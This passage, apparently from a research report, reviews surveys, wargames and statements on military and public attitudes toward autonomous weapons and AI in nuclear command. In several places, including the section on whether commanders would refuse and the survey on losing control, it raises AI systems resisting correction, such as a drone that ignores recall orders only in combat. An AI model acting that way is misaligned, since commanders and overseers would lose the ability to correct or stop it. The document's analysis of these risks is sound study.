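Escalation has received more serious study, though mostly from wargame designers. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues had 214 national security experts play a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had language models simulate teams playing the same game. Jacquelyn Schneider, one of the researchers, had earlier studied air controllers' views of drones.

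The experts came from universities, intelligence agencies, the armed forces and other parts of government. The paper gives no figure for how many had served in the military, so they can't be treated as a military sample. The results are still useful here because people with these backgrounds advise presidents in a crisis.

The experts played in 48 teams, each acting as senior officials advising the president. In the scenario, small Chinese militia boats are manoeuvring dangerously close to an American aircraft carrier and its escorts near Taiwan. The fleet has a new AI defence system that can pick targets and fire by itself, or leave the decision to fire to a person. According to the briefing, full autonomy makes the system 25 to 30 percent more effective in combat. The president's priorities are, in order, protecting American lives, limiting damage to the ships and avoiding escalation.

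The game has two moves:

1. The teams recommend rules for opening fire, including whether the AI may choose targets and whether it may fire on its own. Some teams read that the system assesses threats correctly 70–85 percent of the time, others 95–99 percent. Some read that the crew is well trained on it, others that the crew has had only basic training.
2. The president uses the AI system whatever the team advised. Three days later, a destroyer connected to it opens fire on militia boats and causes significant Chinese casualties. The teams learn that China is either using the incident to tighten its grip on Taiwan or calling for calm, and they recommend a response.

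Neither the system's accuracy nor the crew's training had a significant effect on what the human teams recommended. China's behaviour did.

The system misjudged at most one threat in twenty in the accurate version, and could misjudge almost one in three in the other. The result on accuracy is surprising because senior officers in Lushenko's experiment gave higher ratings to more precise systems, and American infantry wanted at least 90 percent accuracy in telling friend from foe. Perhaps people care about accuracy when a researcher asks them to rate a machine, but less so when a fleet is in danger and they are arguing with four colleagues about what to tell the president.

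But the test was weak. If Lamparth and colleagues split the teams evenly, only about 24 read each description of the system's accuracy, and a difference of 20 percentage points between groups that small could easily go undetected. The finding is a reason to doubt that experts will restrain an inaccurate weapon, but it doesn't prove that they won't.

Human teams that were aggressive before the misfire were aggressive again afterwards 94 percent of the time, and those that had tried to calm things down turned aggressive 65 percent of the time. These figures sound worse than they are because Lamparth and colleagues count collecting foreign intelligence and deterring China from changing the status quo as aggressive, so a cautious team could be counted as aggressive without wanting to shoot at anyone. They also count both firing under full human control and letting the AI fire by itself as aggressive,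 so their measure can't show which teams wanted to keep control.

The game also gave the players time, which they might lack in a fast-moving war. The misfire ended one move, and the teams then discussed a plan for the following week. The study shows how experts respond to an AI system's deadly mistake once the shooting has paused, but not whether they could have stopped the shooting.

#### Why the models can't stand in for officers

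The results are a reason not to use language models in place of officers, even though few surveys of officers exist. The models tested (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all far weaker than current ones) chose about half of the 21 possible actions as often as the humans did but differed on the rest. They were more inclined than the humans to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more inclined to let the AI system pick targets while a person decided whether to fire.

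The simulated advisers rarely disagreed with one another. Lamparth and colleagues told the models in some runs that every player was a strict pacifist and in others that every player was an aggressive sociopath, but the results did not differ significantly. Models that play such different people the same way can't be used to learn how a colonel differs from a diplomat.

The researchers also tested how the president's instructions affected the models. GPT-3.5 recommended firing on Chinese vessels in about 17 more games out of a hundred when the briefing included the president's three priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalation. Every human team received the priorities, so the experiment doesn't show what the teams would have done without them.

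### Nuclear command

Senior officers have been clearest about control when discussing nuclear weapons. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which oversees the American nuclear arsenal, said in October 2024 that AI would improve nuclear command and control. He added that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*.

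Cotton repeated this position to a Senate subcommittee in March 2025, writing in *Statement of General Anthony J. Cotton* (2025) that AI "will remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". He also promised a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. This promise repeats, almost word for word, a sentence from the government's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that appears in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. The repetition is good evidence that the policy survived a change of president, but weak evidence of what Cotton himself was worried about.

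His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has been just as firm that humans should make the decision, and more enthusiastic about the technology. In a 2026 speech covered in GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, Correll said that AI would not replace humans for key decisions, and that the first nation to make full and responsible use of it for sensing, planning and command would gain a "profound, possibly existential advantage". He wanted to turn promising demonstrations into tools that "a commander refuses to deploy without".

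These statements rule out a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself, which few people are proposing. They offer less protection against human approval becoming a formality. A president with a few minutes to respond to a missile warning can't examine the satellite data, and will know only what officers and their software select. The promise of a human in the loop covers "informing" the president as well as carrying out the order, so it could be a strict rule, but one tired officer who glances at a screen and passes the warning on could also satisfy it.

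Keeping nuclear launch decisions with humans will matter more as AI enters the systems that support those decisions. Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who led Project Maven in its early days, wants humans to keep making them. But in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, he expects AI to become part of nuclear command systems over the next decade and to play a larger role in supporting decisions.

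Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon is, for now, giving AI in nuclear operations lower priority than AI in planning, intelligence and office work. They also note that China publicly agreed with the United States in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. Many Chinese experts expect the trouble to start in the conventional battle that might come before a nuclear one, which that agreement doesn't cover.

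### What Chinese military writers fear

Western researchers can't survey Chinese officers, so they read what the officers and their colleagues publish. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) examined 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 that discuss obstacles to military AI. Affiliates of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) or its academies wrote 20 of them. Most of the rest came from the defence industry and civilian universities.

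The authors want China to have military AI, and many see it as a chance to catch up with the United States. They also distrust existing AI. Some doubt that it can tell combatants from civilians. Others worry that commanders will not trust recommendations nobody can explain, or will trust them too much. China has not fought a war in over four decades, so it has little combat data to train the systems on, and data from exercises may prepare them for the wrong kind of fighting.

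Most of the writers Bresnick cites think that emerging technologies could destabilise relations between major powers, for example by encouraging countries to strike first. Some fear that losing control of an AI system would make escalation more likely. In a later article, *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (2024), Bresnick reports that Chinese defence experts expect AI to make military crises harder for Beijing to control and benefit from. Escalation beyond commanders' control is a common theme in this literature, but Western researchers have hardly asked soldiers about it.

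One concern Bresnick lists is that humans may be unable to control AI systems completely, which could endanger society. Apart from Hamilton's story, this is about as close as the evidence from military circles comes to the fear of an AI that resists correction. But Bresnick is summarizing another author's point in one line, and that author may have meant an ordinary malfunction.

Journal articles also don't measure opinion the way a survey does. An academic seeking a grant for explainable AI research has a reason to stress that current AI is hard to explain. Bresnick warns that authors may censor themselves because open criticism of the PLA could damage their careers, so he treats their recommendations for future work as signs of present weakness. That is reasonable, but it means some of the worries he reports are his own inferences.

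More recent writing leans towards adoption. In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025, along with statements by senior officers. They found that the PLA wants AI to link its sensors, units and weapons more closely. Many of its decision-makers are only starting to recognise that this will be difficult and could give an enemy new weaknesses to exploit.

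#### Who commands

Chinese military writers often discuss control as a question of who holds authority. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles in the PLA's official newspaper. The number that explicitly gave the human commander the final say over AI, or responsibility for the decision, rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. The writers usually reason that only a human can bear the risks and responsibilities of war. Finnish officers wrote much the same in survey comments.

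Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same years, so the reassurance grew mostly in proportion to coverage of the subject, and the increase doesn't show that the PLA is growing more anxious. Lim also counted key phrases rather than interpreting each article, and he points out that an official newspaper can't show what officers privately believe.

A Chinese officer might also fear losing authority to his own leaders. By early 2026, investigations and purges had removed five of the six officers whom Xi Jinping appointed to the top military commission in 2022. Lim suggests that Xi hopes AI will make up for commanders he doesn't trust. So an article that calls human commanders irreplaceable may be meant to defend the officer corps as much as to warn about machines. Lim adds that frightened officers may exaggerate how ready their units are, and that AI systems would then learn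 from false reports. He found no article in the newspaper that made this connection.

The Communist Party's principle that "The Party commands the gun" gives it its own reason to keep machines out of command. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* describes an AI commander that researchers at a military laboratory keep confined. Drones and robotic dogs at the front are gaining more freedom to move and fire, but people keep the authority at headquarters. The Party is also wary of giving human subordinates much freedom. Some PLA researchers want officers in the field to decide for themselves how to carry out their orders, but RAND's *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future …* (2026) notes that this conflicts with Beijing's preference for central control.

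### Would commanders refuse?

These fears may all be overstated, because commanders have strong reasons to refuse a weapon they can't control. It could kill their own troops, lose the battle or end their careers. The military also values having people and equipment do as they are told more than most professions do. Infantry soldiers wanted an emergency stop. American fighter pilots resisted an automatic system that might take the controls at the wrong moment, and engineers changed it until it rarely did.

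AI's poor reliability also helps keep humans in control. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, an AI system becomes less dependable as a situation departs from its training data, and war is full of such situations. People therefore have to keep so much control that the machine can hinder more than it helps. The essay gives this as the reason humans still pilot the drones in Ukraine. That remains a fair point about most drones, though by August 2026 there were reports of a deadly attack by a drone guided entirely by AI.

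The counterargument is that speed and habit gradually weaken this refusal. The same essay calls humans a possible "chokepoint" that keeps an army from moving fast enough to win, and predicts that no military will stop developing these systems. After Hamilton's speech, The War Zone likewise expected armed forces to increasingly see the operator in the loop as a hindrance. In the wargame, full autonomy promised a 25 to 30 percent increase in combat effectiveness, and a commander who turns that down may have to explain the decision to sailors' families.

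Commanders have already accepted some weapons on these terms. For decades, ships' close-in guns and Patriot air-defence batteries have been able to engage targets without further human action once someone switches them to that mode, because a person may be too slow to stop an incoming missile. The Hoover essay observes that these weapons caused no global alarm, even after catastrophic mistakes. That is partly reassuring, since the weapons do a narrow job and their crews can switch them off. But their use also shows that commanders will give up approving each shot when they would otherwise be hit.

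Refusal protects against some failures better than others. It works best against a weapon that attacks the wrong targets, because crews can see the mistakes and complain. It works badly when approval turns into a formality, because there is no single moment at which a commander could refuse. Israeli officers described checks that shrank to about 20 seconds as the machine kept proving right, and each shorter check probably seemed reasonable at the time. Correll wants commanders to refuse to deploy without a tool, which would leave them in no position to refuse the tool itself.

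Escalation is an even harder problem, because one side's caution doesn't slow the other side's software. The person who refuses may also be overruled. In the wargame, the president switched on the AI system regardless of what his advisers had recommended.

Commanders can refuse an AI system that resists correction only if they see the problem early. Any sane commander would send back a drone that ignored a recall order in trials. But if the drone resisted only in combat, where the orders and the rewards for disobeying them were different, the commander would already have accepted it.

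## How soldiers' views compare with those of the public and of AI engineers

A survey of soldiers is hard to interpret without a comparison group. Nearly half of Australian cadets would not willingly deploy beside a fully autonomous armed robot, but that figure alone doesn't show whether they are more cautious than civilians. Researchers have seldom put the same questions to soldiers and civilians. The West Point study compared their answers about an aircraft task and some general attitudes to AI. Two older surveys compared their views on autonomous weapons, with conflicting results about which group was more favourable.

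### Soldiers and roboticists in 2007

*Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, a 2007 study by Moshkina and Arkin, surveyed 430 people online about when robots may use lethal force. Both researchers worked in a robotics laboratory at Georgia Tech, and the US Army Research Office funded them. Their project also included designing an "artificial conscience" to make armed robots obey the laws of war.

The 430 respondents sorted themselves into groups. Of the respondents, 234 had experience of robotics research, 127 had military experience and 69 had made policy. The other 116 had done none of these and represented the public. The groups overlap, since 27 percent of the roboticists, or about 63 people, also had a military background. They make up about half of the military group, so any comparison between soldiers and roboticists counts them on both sides.

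Moshkina and Arkin asked about a human soldier, a robot under a soldier's control, and an autonomous robot that makes its own decisions, including decisions to kill. These are the shares who accepted each one in situations that involve taking human life, averaged over open warfare and covert operations at home and abroad:

| Group | Human soldier | Robot under a soldier's control | Autonomous robot |
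|---|---|---|---|
| Military experience | 79% | 70% | 44% |
| Policymaking experience | 81% | 71% | 45% |
| Robotics research experience | 65% | 54% | 31% |
| Public | 64% | 49% | 25% |

People with military experience, the public and roboticists disagreed much more about killing in war than about autonomy. People with military experience were 19 points more likely than the public to accept the autonomous robot, but they were also 15 points more likely to accept a human soldier in the same situations. Replacing the soldier with the robot lowered acceptance by 35 points among people with military experience, 39 among the public and 34 among roboticists.

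Acceptance also varied more with the robot's job than between the two groups. If an autonomous robot had to follow the same rules of engagement as a human soldier, 85 percent of the military group accepted it for reconnaissance but only 32 percent for crowd control, compared with 77 and 21 percent of the public.

The military group was somewhat more optimistic than the public about the consequences. Fifty-eight percent saw the risk to civilians as a significant concern, compared with 67 percent of the public. Sixty-two percent thought robots would make wars easier to start, compared with 74 percent of the public.

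Sixty percent of the military group and 65 percent of the public also thought it acceptable for a robot to refuse an unethical order. Moshkina and Arkin suggest that respondents valued ethical behaviour more than human control. That reads too much into the answers, because respondents were told that the order was unethical, and human soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders. Respondents might have answered differently about a robot that could mistake a proper order for an unethical one.

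The sample was far from representative. Moshkina and Arkin recruited through robotics newsletters, The Economist, Military History Magazine and handouts to student officers at Georgia Tech, and most participants had to request a link. They also emailed 268 state legislators and senators, of whom 13 responded. They ran statistical tests only on the responses from roboticists, the group they had reached most thoroughly. The survey is best treated as a historical record, but it asked the same questions about people and machines, which is still a better design than most.

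### Carpenter's poll in 2013

*US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) reports a YouGov poll of Americans from 10 to 12 May 2013. Pollsters described weapons that choose targets and fire by themselves, "without a human in the loop", and asked people how they felt about the trend toward using "completely autonomous" ones in war. Of all respondents, 55 percent were opposed (39 percent strongly), 26 percent were in favour and 18 percent were unsure.

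Half of the 1,000 respondents read about "robotic weapons" and half about "lethal robots". Carpenter found almost no difference in opposition between the two groups, which is good evidence that the opposition did not come from the frightening name used by the campaign against "killer robots".

In openDemocracy's *How scared are people of “killer robots” and why does it matter?*, Carpenter writes that military personnel, veterans and their families were more opposed to autonomous weapons than the general public, and that active-duty troops were the most opposed. One active-duty respondent wrote, "Humans are the moral check on military actions."

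This is the opposite of the 2007 result, but the finding about active-duty troops probably depends on very few people. About 1.4 million of roughly 240 million American adults were on active duty in 2013, so a sample of 1,000 that matched the population would have included about six of them. The finding about veterans and military families is more reliable because there are many more of them, but family members may not share the views of the relative who serves. Carpenter reports in Good Authority that the families of active-duty personnel were more favourable to the weapons than the personnel were.

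Carpenter also reports that members of the public who supported autonomous weapons mostly wanted to protect American troops, but that active-duty respondents did not share this reasoning. In the 2007 survey, 83 percent of people with military experience saw saving soldiers' lives as a significant benefit of robots. Australian cadets also rated reduced harm to their own forces among the most important benefits. Carpenter had so few active-duty respondents that her result is weak evidence that troops are indifferent to this benefit.

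The two surveys also described different weapons. The robots in the 2007 survey were assumed to follow the laws of war, while the 2013 question stressed that no human would be in the loop. Both surveys predate the war in Ukraine and modern AI, so neither shows whether soldiers now view autonomous weapons more or less favourably than civilians do.

### Nine countries in 2026

The best recent evidence on the public comes from Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*. Between 28 January and 2 March 2026, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 internet users in each of nine countries. They rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). These are average ratings in four of the countries:

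| Use of AI | United States | Britain | Finland | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.22 | 5.08 | 5.04 | 5.50 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | 5.15 | 4.94 | 5.02 | 5.47 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.99 | 4.71 | 4.98 | 5.52 |
| Identifying potential targets for air strikes | 4.85 | 4.67 | 4.93 | 5.41 |
| Suggesting attacks during combat | 4.83 | 4.45 | 4.58 | 5.40 |
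| Destroying enemy units without human intervention | 4.31 | 3.89 | 4.22 | 4.98 |

The last use had the lowest average in all nine countries, but it fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain. The averages in the other five countries were 4.15 in Germany, 4.42 in France, 4.65 in Italy, 4.87 in Spain and 5.06 in Taiwan. Jungherr and colleagues conclude that the public is uneasy mainly about autonomous killing and does not oppose military AI in general.

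Yet the same people strongly agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Average agreement on a seven-point scale was 6.05 in the United States and 6.13 in Britain, and the lowest average was 5.49, in China. Taken literally, this view implies a very low rating for a machine that kills without human intervention.

The wording probably explains much of this. The sixth use was an AI-controlled "defence system" that destroys "enemy units", which respondents could easily picture as a machine shooting down drones. The statement about life and death mentions no enemy and makes a principle sound obvious. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that their description was defensive and expect an offensive weapon would have met more principled opposition.

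The averages may also overstate public support somewhat, because people with principled objections to autonomous killing were more likely to give no rating. The share of people who chose "cannot assess" for all six uses ranged from 6.6 percent in China to 28.5 percent in France.

#### What goes with support

People who thought AI was good for society were the most favourable to its military use. Respondents who rated AI's benefits one point higher on the seven-point scale rated the six military uses 0.45 points higher on average, after adjustment for other attitudes, age, sex and education. Each extra point of hawkishness, or willingness to use military force, was associated with an average rating 0.17 points higher. Principled opposition to autonomous weapons made no clear difference to the average rating, but it was associated with lower ratings for the autonomous use.

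People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more favourable to military AI, which Jungherr and colleagues had not expected. They suggest that some people consider AI dangerous and conclude that their own country needs it because rivals will have it. This is plausible, and some Finnish officers reasoned similarly. Another possible explanation is that some respondents choose high numbers whatever the question. That would also help explain the unexpected finding that people with more confidence in international rules were more favourable too.

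Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in support. Finns gave autonomous force a low rating, while Spaniards, who live much farther from Russia, gave it a higher one. This makes Finland's border with Russia a less convincing explanation for its officers' impatience with limits. Within Finland, though, people who distrusted Russia more were slightly more favourable to military AI. Jungherr and colleagues also advise caution in comparing national averages, because people in different countries may use the scale differently.

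### American polls from the same weeks

Americans gave much less permissive answers when asked about taking a human life. The *National Tracking Poll* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for safeguards on AI, asked 2,200 adults whether they would ever let AI weapons "decide on their own when to take a human life". Twenty-nine percent said they would, 57 percent said they would not and 14 percent were unsure. The poll ran from 6 to 8 March, early in the war against Iran.

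Less than two weeks earlier, on 25 February, 79 percent of 1,976 adults had said that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, according to Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026). The share was 81 percent among both Democrats and Republicans. The two polls worded nearly the same question in opposite ways, and the share in favour of human control differed by 22 points. Part of the difference may be because some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, or because some changed their minds when the war began.

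The February poll, commissioned by ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, also let respondents choose a middle option of researching AI-controlled weapons without deploying them. According to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 49 percent supported this option and only 21 percent favoured deployment.

A yes-or-no question about support would misclassify that 49 percent as supporters or opponents. Giving senior American officers the same middle option would show whether those who supported machine-directed warfare but didn't trust it wanted only research.

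### Rivals, troops and blame

Public support for autonomous weapons rises when pollsters give people a reason to support them. Michael Horowitz, who later worked on the West Point study, published two survey experiments in 2016. Americans were more willing to develop the weapons if other countries or armed groups were developing them, and more willing to use them if they would protect American troops. Opposition fell from 48 to 27 percent when respondents were told that the weapons would protect troops and work better than remotely operated ones.

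Carpenter criticised Horowitz's study in Duck of Minerva, an international relations blog. They disagreed about the Martens clause, a provision in the laws of war that appeals to the "dictates of the public conscience". Horowitz thought it too early to say that autonomous weapons violated this standard, because public opposition depended on context. Carpenter replied that Horowitz had tested only contexts that favoured the weapons, and had not told participants that they might malfunction, kill civilians or make war more likely.

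She is right that the contexts were one-sided. Lushenko's experiment varied both advantages and harms, and civilian deaths changed officers' ratings more than anything else. They might have had the same effect on the public's ratings. Her preference for questions with no context is less convincing, because respondents then imagine their own. Many supporters in her 2013 poll had evidently imagined American soldiers in danger.

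Carpenter also writes that 50 percent of Horowitz's respondents remained strongly opposed after reading the favourable scenarios. This is hard to reconcile with her figure for his baseline, where only 48 percent were opposed at all.

Later polls also found that public support for AI weapons depends on whether rivals are developing them. In the older one, by Brookings, 30 percent of adult internet users wanted AI technologies developed for warfare and 39 percent did not. If adversaries were already developing them, 45 percent were in favour and 25 percent against. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a 2025 Gallup poll in which 48 percent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 percent supported it. Gallup says support depends on other nations developing the weapons first.

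These polls measured support rather than trust, so they cannot be compared with Lushenko's finding that officers did not trust a technology more when a rival had adopted it.

*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three experiments with a representative sample of Americans. The experiments vary how much autonomy a system has and separately measure support for using force, trust in the system, and how much people blame drone operators when a mistake kills civilians. They also distinguish belief in the system's reliability from the kind of trust one has in another person.

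The question about blame would be valuable in a military survey because soldiers would be the ones blamed. An operator who expects the public to blame her for the machine's mistake has a reason to reject its advice even when she thinks the machine is reliable. Running the same experiment with drone crews would show whether they expect more blame than civilians would give them.

The wider literature often blurs these distinctions. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviews 251 works on public attitudes to AI, 29 of them on security. On average, the works use the word "trust" more than 100 times each, though only about a tenth focus on it. The review also reports that people tend to be more favourable when AI adds to human abilities than when it replaces human judgment, which fits the ratings from the nine countries.

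### The people who build AI

AI researchers have been more hostile to autonomous weapons than any other large group in these surveys. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a September and October 2019 survey of people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Of the 3,030 people contacted, 524 answered at least part of it.

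The researchers considered whether colleagues in their country should work on three kinds of technology for its armed forces or intelligence agencies:

| Technology | Strongly opposed | Average, from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support) |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 58% | −1.3 |
| Surveillance tools | 20% | −0.3 |
| Logistics algorithms | 6% | 0.5 |

Zhang and colleagues defined lethal autonomous weapons as systems that can target and fire on their own once a human has activated them. Of the respondents who opposed work on these weapons, 42 percent said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation took on such work. This group made up 31 percent of everyone who answered the question, which implies that about 74 percent were opposed to some degree.

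Respondents can threaten to resign in a questionnaire without having to follow through, so the 31 percent is better read as a measure of strong feeling. In 2018, however, some 3,000 Google employees did protest, signing a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, the Pentagon's computer vision programme, and Google let the contract lapse. Fifty-nine percent of the researchers supported that decision, and 9 percent opposed it. The programme continued, and its successor helped American forces select targets in the 2026 war against Iran.

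#### Trust in the armed forces

Researchers in the United States also trusted the American military much less than the public did. On a scale from 0 to 3, they rated their trust in it to shape advanced AI in the public interest at 0.73 on average. The American public had given it 1.56 in a similar survey in 2018. Zhang and colleagues had only 56 ratings from researchers working in the United States, but the small sample can't explain a gap this large. Researchers trusted the United Nations more than the public did, with averages of 1.74 and 1.06.

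This kind of trust differs from a soldier's trust in a machine. An engineer may expect an autonomous weapon to work perfectly and still refuse to build it because she does not trust the government that would own it. Better test results would not persuade her, though they might persuade an infantry sergeant who worries that the weapon will hit his own platoon.

The term "AI engineers" also fits the sample only loosely, because about 80 percent worked in universities and a third were still studying for a doctorate. People who build products at large companies may be less likely to publish at these conferences and may have different views.

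*Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence*, RAND's 2022 study of software engineers, found that about a third of respondents at three large Silicon Valley companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. Respondents were generally comfortable with a range of other military uses. Opposition was much lower than among the conference authors, but RAND asked about lethal uses more broadly, not only about weapons that choose their own targets.

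Both surveys were conducted before ChatGPT was released and should be read as records of opinion at the time. Many more people have since gone to work on AI, some of them at companies that make weapons. Those who objected most may have avoided such jobs, so engineers now working in defence are probably less opposed than the researchers surveyed in 2019.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon were in a dispute over how the armed forces could use Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic wanted to prevent its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose.

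Anthropic argued that current AI models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person in control. The Pentagon argued that a private supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. Both arguments have some force. A company knows its own product's weaknesses and does not have to sell it for every use. But voters cannot remove a company's executives, and a commander needs to know that a disagreement over terms will not make software unavailable during a war.

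Anthropic's objection was narrow. The Washington Post reported in March 2026 that Claude was central to the American campaign against Iran, so the company was not refusing military work or even all work connected with attacks. Its objection was about reliability and could disappear as the models improve. In this respect it resembles the conditions that American infantry soldiers set for autonomous weapons more than the moral objections in Carpenter's poll.

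The dispute is weaker evidence of what Anthropic's staff think. In 2018 Google employees objected to what their leaders had agreed to, while in 2026 Anthropic's leaders set the limits themselves. Anthropic's employees may have agreed with those limits, wanted stricter ones or thought the company should leave such decisions to the government. A company known for limits on military use will also probably attract engineers who approve of them, which would make its staff a poor guide to the views of engineers elsewhere.

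The public mostly sided with Anthropic. In the poll that ITIF commissioned, 53 percent said AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, while 29 percent said companies must give the military full access. Forty-seven percent called penalising Anthropic government overreach, and 29 percent thought it necessary for national security. Forty-five percent opposed using emergency laws to force companies to comply, and 35 percent were in favour. YouGov (2026) also found in early March that more Americans supported than opposed limits on the military's use of AI tools.

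These results do not show that people want companies to govern weapons. The alternative, "full access", is unattractive, and the main question combined autonomous weapons with domestic surveillance, and many people oppose surveillance for other reasons. A respondent who would prefer that Congress set the limits might have chosen the company only because Congress was not an option.

Military surveys offer no good comparison. Lushenko tested how American and international regulation affects officers' trust, but not how limits set by the manufacturer affect it. Officers who welcome rules from Congress might resent the same rules from a supplier.

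### Who expects to lose control

The researchers who surveyed American, Australian and European military personnel did not ask about an AI system that resists correction. A 2026 survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, came closer to this topic. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, 2026) describes it as a survey of policymakers, military planners and technical experts about AI risk, including the loss of control. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that it had 111 respondents.

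Thirty-three percent of them expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain it, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*. They were more concerned about how people would use AI, since 72 percent ranked misuse by adversaries among the three greatest AI threats to national security.

The 33 percent figure does not describe soldiers, because military planners were only part of a small and mixed group. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, supported the project, and people already worried about those dangers may have been more willing to take part. The survey does show that national security professionals will answer a question about permanent loss of control, so researchers have little reason to omit it from surveys at military schools.

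The public is also worried, though about less specific risks. In the nine-country survey, Americans gave an average of 5.59 out of 7 to the statement that unchecked AI development could threaten humanity's existence, and 5.27 to the statement about the risk of losing control over their lives as AI takes over decisions. Neither statement mentions weapons or a date.

In 2019, AI researchers placed less importance than the public on making AI systems safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values, and slightly more on preventing critical failures such as a regional power cut. But 68 percent of them wanted AI safety research to have higher priority. These answers are seven years old, and researchers now work with far more capable systems.

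### The groups side by side

The table compares results on autonomous weapons or robots. The wording has been shortened, but it keeps the details most likely to affect the answers:

| Group | Date | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior American officers (Lushenko) | October 2023 | Trust in a fully autonomous military technology, which usually did not carry out strikes | .59 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
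| Australian cadets (Galliott and Wyatt) | Early 2019 | Deploying with a potentially lethal robot that sets its own tasks and needs no human input | About 47% unwilling |
| People with military experience (Moshkina and Arkin) | 2007 | Using an autonomous robot in situations that involve taking human life | 44% accept |
| People without it, the "public" group (Moshkina and Arkin) | 2007 | The same | 25% accept |
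| American public (Carpenter) | May 2013 | The trend toward "completely autonomous" weapons in war | 55% oppose, 26% favour |
| American public (Jungherr and colleagues) | January–March 2026 | An AI defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention | 4.31 on a scale from 1 to 7 |
| American public (ARI) | March 2026 | AI weapons that decide on their own when to take a human life | 57% disagree, 29% agree |
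| Machine-learning researchers (Zhang and colleagues) | Autumn 2019 | Colleagues developing lethal autonomous weapons for their country's military | 58% strongly oppose |

The table cannot be used to rank the groups. The two American polls from 2026 sampled the same population within weeks of each other, yet that population looks mildly favourable in one and clearly opposed in the other. A gap of that size between soldiers and civilians could therefore come entirely from differences in the questions asked.

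Comparisons within a single survey are more reliable, and in these, officers, cadets, roboticists and the public in nine countries all rated full autonomy lower than a system that leaves some control with a person. This is the best-supported similarity between soldiers and everyone else, but it doesn't show how much control each group wants, because "some control" could mean approving every shot or only being able to press a stop button.

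The finding that AI researchers trust the American military less than the public does also holds, because Zhang and colleagues asked both groups similar questions only about a year apart. AI researchers are probably more opposed to autonomous weapons than soldiers are, too, but the evidence is less direct because the researchers were judging what colleagues should build, while officers and cadets were judging what to trust or serve beside. In the 2007 survey, which asked both groups identical questions, 31 percent of roboticists accepted an autonomous robot, compared with 44 percent of people with military experience. Half of the military group were also roboticists, so the gap may have been larger between people who belonged to only one group.

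West Point cadets and young civilians also answered identical questions about AI in general, but the surveys were three years apart, so it is hard to attribute differences in their answers to military life.

Soldiers were more accepting of autonomous weapons than civilians in 2007 and more opposed in 2013, but neither sample was good enough to establish which group was more favorable, even at the time. No comparable evidence supports the common assumption that soldiers favor them more.

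The nine-country survey gives a rough idea of what a better comparison would find. Men were only 0.1 points more favourable than women on the seven-point scale, and each extra year of age added about 0.01 points. Soldiers' views should therefore differ very little from the public's just because soldiers are younger and more often male. Views on the use of force and the benefits of AI mattered more. If soldiers were one point more hawkish than civilians and half a point less impressed by AI's benefits, the effects of these two differences would almost cancel out.

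## How attitudes in the ranks affect pressure to adopt autonomous weapons

Soldiers' opinions of autonomous weapons may differ little from those of civilians, but soldiers have more chances to act on them. Officers write the requirements for new weapons and help decide which ones to buy. Operators can use a weapon, ignore it or switch it off. Senior commanders tell politicians what the armed forces need. Scepticism can have more effect in a procurement office, where a colonel might keep a weapon out of the army altogether, than in the field, where a sergeant can usually only decline to use it.

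### Buying, using and advising

In April 2008, Robert Gates, then US defense secretary, told Air Force officers that getting more surveillance aircraft to Iraq and Afghanistan had been "like pulling teeth" because people were stuck in old ways of doing business. Many of the aircraft he wanted were drones flown by human pilots on the ground. A shortage of trained crews also limited their deployment, so officers' preferences were only part of the problem. Even so, Gates had to press the services for months to get a technology that commanders in both wars wanted.

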